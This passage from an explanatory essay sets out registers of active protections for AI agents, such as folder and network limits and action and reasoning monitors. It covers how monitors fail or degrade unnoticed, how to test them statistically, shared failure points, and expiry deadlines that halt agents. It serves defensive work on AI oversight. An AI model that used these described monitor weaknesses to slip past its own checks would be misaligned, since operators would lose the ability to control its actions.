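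| Folder limits | The location of each file change | 06:00 today, refused an outside write | Working | Stop all writing | Nobody needed | No permission given |
| Network limits | The destination of each connection | 06:05 today, refused a test address | Working | Disconnect from the internet | Nobody needed | No permission given |
| Action log | Every command that runs | 14:15 today, recorded a test command | Working | Start no new work | Nobody needed | No permission given |

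Each column prevents a particular mistake. The "what it senses" column shows the engineer that the folder limits don't depend on the failed monitor. The reasoning monitor is marked "unverified" even though its server is running normally, because the new model may write its reasoning differently. "Confirmed" means that a named person replied, since a message can be sent but never read.

The register also shows when one weakness could make another worse. The reasoning monitor's fallback relies on people to approve irreversible actions, and the action monitor's outage may send those same people many more requests. Someone has to consider both rows together before extending either permission. The software should also record which protections share a server, a supplier or a model, because a failure in any of these could change several rows at once.

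A separate program that the agents can't access should run the tests and record the results. OpenAI says that it monitors every training run of its most capable models. Statements like this about monitoring coverage would be more informative if they included the date and result of the last such test.

One test is enough to detect an outage, but not a monitor that has become less accurate. Suppose a healthy monitor blocks 89% of dangerous actions and a damaged one blocks 50%. The damaged monitor would pass a single test half the time. If a monitor instead had to block at least eight of ten different test actions, the healthy one would pass about 91% of the time and the damaged one about 5%. Operators would retest the 9% of healthy monitors that fail, using new actions.

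### Do such registers work?

There is little direct evidence that a register of active protections prevents mistakes. Nuclear plants have used bypass panels for decades, and the NRC's 2016 *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* identified no issues with Guide 1.47. This means the regulator saw no need to change its advice, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the panels have prevented. A good test would give some operators a register and others only the usual alerts, introduce hidden failures in a simulator, and compare how often each group relied on a missing protection. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI agents.

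The accidents are better evidence of how registers fail. The same fault affected the Cambrian display and the protection it described. The Spanair list showed a possible symptom of a wider fault as an isolated defect. The pilots' eye movements suggest that operators can also leave an accurate register unread, so the software should use it directly. For example, it could refuse to start a database migration while the action monitor's row shows "no verdicts", even if no operator has read it.

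Deadlines can also pass without consequence. The Cambrian speed limits were "temporary", which under the industry's standard normally means six months at most. Some had been in place since 2014, because the railway hoped to close or upgrade the crossings instead. Keeping these limits was cautious because they made the crossings safer, but people can extend permission to run without a protection in the same way. An expiry date needs a consequence that takes effect unless somebody acts. In the reactor, the operators must trip the channel or shut down. In the example register, if the monitor is still silent at 14:32, the agents finish their current step and stop.
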